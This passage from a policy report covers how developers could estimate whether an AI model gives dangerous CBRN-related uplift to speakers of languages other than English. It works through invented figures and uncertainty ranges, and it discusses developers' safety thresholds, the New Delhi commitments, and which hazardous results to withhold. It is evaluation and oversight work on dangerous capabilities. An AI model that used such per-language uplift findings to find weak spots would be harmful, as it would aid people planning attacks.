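Changing one input at a time understates the total uncertainty. The L speaker gains 2 points if *m* and *q* are both at the bottom of their ranges, and 43 if both are at the top. An analyst can use a computer to draw all the inputs at random thousands of times, then report the range that contains 95% of the results. *m* and *q* should not be drawn independently, though, because both depend partly on how well software handles L. If translation into L turns out to be poor, the model's own answers in L probably are too.

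No single change in the table raises the L speaker's gain above the English reader's 43 points. The English reader's gain is also uncertain and falls to 34 points if the model supplies 60% of the missing items instead of 70%, but that is still above the L speaker's highest figure of 33. However, lowering the number of items needed from ten to eight is enough to make the L speaker's gain larger. A report should therefore show results for several versions of the task, because a range calculated for one version would make the ranking look much more certain than it is.

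Results like these also go out of date. If the next model answered as well in L as in English, *q* would rise from 0.5 to 0.7 and the L speaker's gain would rise from 14 points to 33, even if nothing new had been published.

### Checking the result with people

A small study cannot check the success rates directly. With 20 L speakers in each group, the calculation predicts about three successes with the model and none or one without it, even before allowing for skill. Chance could easily produce different counts.

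Coverage is easier to test. The timed search described earlier can include a group that has the model, and we predict that this group will score 17 points higher on average. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points, 20 people per group give a 95% confidence interval of about 9 points either side of the measured difference.

Suppose the group without the model scores 66%, as predicted, but the group with it scores only 74%. Then *q* is 8 ÷ 34, or about 0.24, and the predicted success rate with the model falls from 15.5% to 4.9%. The interval for *q* runs from zero to about 0.5, so a study of this size would detect a large error but not a moderate one.

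The same data can test the assumption of independence. If people with the model have 83% of the items on average, and the items are independent, about 3 of the 20 people should have all ten items that the task needs. If 9 do, people who have one item are probably more likely to have the others, and the assessor should replace the simple formula with the pattern that the participants showed.

It also makes sense to run the whole calculation for English first, because the result can be compared with existing trials. The invented English reader gains 43 points, about three times the gain that Active Site measured in cell culture. If real inputs gave a similar figure for cell culture, that would suggest the method overstates uplift, and the assessor should find out why before applying it to a language with no trials.

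### What developers' thresholds ask

Developers compare their evidence with thresholds in their safety frameworks to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. The definitions of users described earlier do not name a language, but the wording of a threshold can imply one.

OpenAI illustrates its middle tier for CBRN risks with information that someone without specialist training would struggle to find in manuals or on the open internet. How hard it is to find depends on which languages that person reads. An answer in a free English handbook may meet this description for an L speaker but not for an English reader. In practice, "someone" means an English reader, because developers mostly test in English.

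One criterion in the *Preparedness Framework* could account for language without being rewritten. OpenAI tracks a risk closely only if it is "net new", meaning that people could not already bring about the outcome with existing tools, "including at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An L speaker who cannot use English manuals is a different actor from an English reader, so an outcome could be net new for the L speaker but not for the English reader.

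One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Anthropic gives no baseline date or list of tools for this threshold, unlike its threshold for novel weapons. It recommends that developers show that users will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, which suggests measuring uplift as a difference in probability more than as a ratio.

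Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a "tracked" level below its "critical" level. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article about the update, both CBRN levels concern help for actors with low to medium resources but differ in whether the harm is "significant" or "severe". Actors with medium resources might be able to pay a translator whom actors with few resources could not afford, so the two groups may need different baselines in L.

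When deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, Google DeepMind also considers which other models are publicly available. It reasons that if those models are as capable as the new one and have few safeguards, releasing the new one probably adds little risk. This argument needs checking in each language, because the other models may match the new one in English but be much worse in L.

#### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

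Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" don't specify a scale. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that the threshold for biological and chemical risks could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. In the ten-item example without the allowance for skill, the English reader would meet a rule that at least half of users must succeed with the model, but the L speaker with translation would not. If the rule were instead that success must at least quintuple, only the L speaker with translation would meet it.

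Gupta and colleagues require a minimum gain of a tenth of the scale, which is 10 points for a success rate. With hands-on skill at 40%, the ten-item task gives a gain of 17 points in English and 6 in L, so only the English gain meets the minimum. If eight items are enough, the gains are 7 points in English and 19 in L, so only the gain in L meets it.

In the first case, the English result already justifies strong safeguards. A developer normally trains one model for everyone, so a lower figure in L does not change whether to build them, though the developer still needs to check that they work in L. In the second case, the uplift in L does change the decision, because a developer that tested only in English would conclude that the model was below the threshold.

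OpenAI says that it has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out. If evaluators applied that rule to every untested language, almost any capable model would count as crossing the threshold, because they can rule out very little across 7,000 languages without testing. It would be more workable to apply the rule only where a rough estimate exists and its range includes the threshold. With the allowance for skill, the L speaker's gain on the ten-item task could be anywhere from less than 1 point to 17, so the rule would apply to L until someone narrowed the range.

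### Deciding which languages to test

No developer can run a trial in every language, so some weighting is unavoidable. In its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google DeepMind calls its estimates of expected harm from threat scenarios highly uncertain, but still uses them to decide which scenarios to examine first. Language weights should likewise be used only to decide which languages to test first.

The number of speakers of each language is the obvious starting point, but it needs a correction for people who work in English anyway. The third user in the example speaks L but gains almost exactly as much as the English reader, so an English test already covers that person. If a fifth of L speakers are like this, a test in L would add coverage of the other four fifths.

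Weighting uplift by number of speakers can rank languages in the opposite order from weighting it by expected threat. Suppose uplift is 6 points in L and 20 points in another language, M, and L has ten times as many speakers. Weighted by speakers, L counts three times as much as M. But if a government has reason to expect equal numbers of serious attempts among speakers of the two languages, M counts more than three times as much as L. An assessor should publish the ranking by speakers and explain any departure from it as far as security allows.

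#### Threat evidence without suspicion of a community

A threat assessment of particular groups can easily become one of everyone who speaks their language. Suppose analysts thought that one English speaker in a million and five M speakers in a million would attempt something dangerous. The rate in M would be five times as high, but 999,995 of every million M speakers would not attempt it. A developer therefore learns almost nothing about a person's intentions from the fact that they write in M.

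Developers should use the weights to decide where to test, not how closely to monitor a user or how readily a model should refuse. A model that refused more chemistry questions in language M would mostly take help away from students and technicians, who may have few other sources. It would do little to stop a determined person, who could switch to another language or model.

The evidence behind the weights also needs scrutiny. Developers find more misuse where they look harder, so extra monitoring of M would produce more reports from M, which would then seem to justify the monitoring. Region is another poor guide, because people in more than 20 countries speak Arabic or Spanish, and a threat in one of those countries does not justify a weight on the whole language. It would be fairer to base weights on specific, dated evidence about organisations, and to have someone outside the developer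 review them.

A user's country can matter as much as their language. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same answer may be more serious in a country with weak controls on biological materials. The strength of these controls belongs with hands-on skill in the calculation, as part of the chance that an informed person can carry out the task. It applies to everyone in the country, whatever language they use.

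#### Three tiers of coverage

The Frontier Model Forum suggests sorting languages into three tiers. The first would have full capability coverage, for languages chosen by number of speakers, presence of risk actors, available resources, and variety of language families and scripts. The second would have basic coverage, and the third would give low-resource languages a safety floor and some research funding. The Forum wants broader coverage than this for tests of whether safeguards hold.

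The tiers are a sensible way to ration scarce experts, but they have a drawback for measuring uplift. Choosing languages partly by available resources favours those with plenty of text and many trained specialists. Readers of these languages are more likely to have a baseline close to the English one, so the most detailed work would go to languages for which the English figure is already a fair guide. Languages like Khmer would fall into the third tier, where nobody would estimate a baseline.

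A developer could avoid this by using the rough calculation to decide which languages move to the first tier. A checklist search and a set of model questions cost far less than a trial with people, so a team could run them in many languages. If the whole range of possible uplift for a language lies below the threshold, say from 1 to 4 points, the team could stop there. If the range includes the threshold, as it does for L, the language would move to the first tier and get a study with participants. The team should repeat the cheap tests with each major model, because a rise in *q* could raise a language's uplift above the threshold.

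### The New Delhi commitments

Governments and companies took up multilingual testing at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory*, the companies announcing the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen. The two commitments cover measuring how people use AI in the economy and evaluating AI across languages and cultures.

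The second commitment, quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, is for organisations and governments to work together on test data, benchmarks and skills for evaluating AI in "under-represented languages and cultural contexts". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presents both as safety commitments, but the stated purpose of the second is to make AI systems effective for more people, which is a different aim from finding out whether a model gives someone dangerous help.

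The companies' commitment is also easy to overstate. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a clear though nonbinding requirement that developers run multilingual evaluations. The commitment is weaker than that, since a company could help build a benchmark without ever testing its own model on it. Bhatia and colleagues worry about box-checking, and they want evaluators who are independent of the developers, regular publication of detailed results, and local experts and speakers involved from the design stage onwards.

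The commitments could still help measure uplift. Native speakers who write questions about farming or medicine for a benchmark could also write a cell-culture checklist, and the same translators and graders could work on both. But making models more useful in L also raises *q*, and with it the uplift of everyone who uses L, including the few who mean harm. This is a reason to measure the baseline first, before people get used to a good chatbot. It doesn't justify leaving L speakers with a worse model, since nearly all of the benefit goes to ordinary users.

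### What to report for each language

A single multilingual score would hide what the example showed. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately by language, by dialect or script where relevant, and by type of harm, along with how much the raters disagreed. It also proposes standard datasheets that state the threat model, baseline, cultural assumptions and any limits on handling the material.

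For a harmless proxy topic, an entry for L might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Users | Adults who read L and a little English, with one college course in biology |
| Resources without the model | One week, web search, video and a named translation program; AI summaries blocked; date of the study |
| Coverage without the model | 66% with the translation program, 32% without it |
| Model | Name and version; participants wrote in L |
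| Coverage with the model | 83% |
| Success without and with the model | 0.6% and 6.2%, if all ten items are necessary and 40% of informed people can do the work |
| Range for the gain | Less than 1 to 17 points, depending mostly on *q* |
| If eight items are enough | Gain of 19 points |
| Human evidence | Timed search with 20 people per group; no trial of the whole task |
| Grading | Two specialists fluent in L, with their rate of agreement |
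| Not covered | People with no biology course; other dialects of L |

Developers should present the table for L beside the same table for English, so that readers can judge whether L speakers gain more than English speakers. The entry for human evidence is especially important because, without it, readers can't tell a calculated success rate from one measured in a trial. Developers should also list the languages for which they have no baseline.

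### What to withhold

For a hazardous subject, the same table could do harm. Someone planning an attack might learn from it where a model adds most to public information, or which language holds information that English sources lack. A table of safeguard failures by language would be even more useful to them. The risk grows with detail. A statement that uplift in L is below the threshold reveals little, but a list of the checklist items that a model supplied in L could serve as a guide.

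Developers can therefore publish the method, the definition of the baseline, the results for harmless topics and the overall conclusion for each language. They should withhold the hazardous checklist, results for single items, the names of sources and any unfixed safeguard weakness. It is harder to decide whether to publish coverage figures for a hazardous topic. A broad band, such as "similar to English" or "much lower than English", would let readers follow the reasoning without showing them exactly how much each language covers, but even bands may reveal too much for some subjects.

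A developer can also use secrecy to hide that it never looked. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to be open about methods and aggregate results while keeping sensitive items private, but it does not specify how detailed a breakdown of results can be before it becomes sensitive. Anthropic's rules for risk reports partly address the secrecy problem. They allow redactions for legal reasons, to protect intellectual property or privacy, or for public safety, but Anthropic commits to disclosing that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. A reader would then at least know that a result for L existed.

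Someone outside the company still has to see the full table. Anthropic requires outside review when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has passed its threshold for automated AI research. It gives the reviewers a version with few redactions and asks them to judge publicly whether the cuts were reasonable. A redacted table of languages would not trigger this review by itself, but Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can request a public or private review of any report. To review uplift by language, the reviewers would also need people who read those languages. National AI safety institutes are well placed to provide them, and the Frontier Model Forum suggests that these institutes bring together native-speaking specialists and supply secure facilities for the work.
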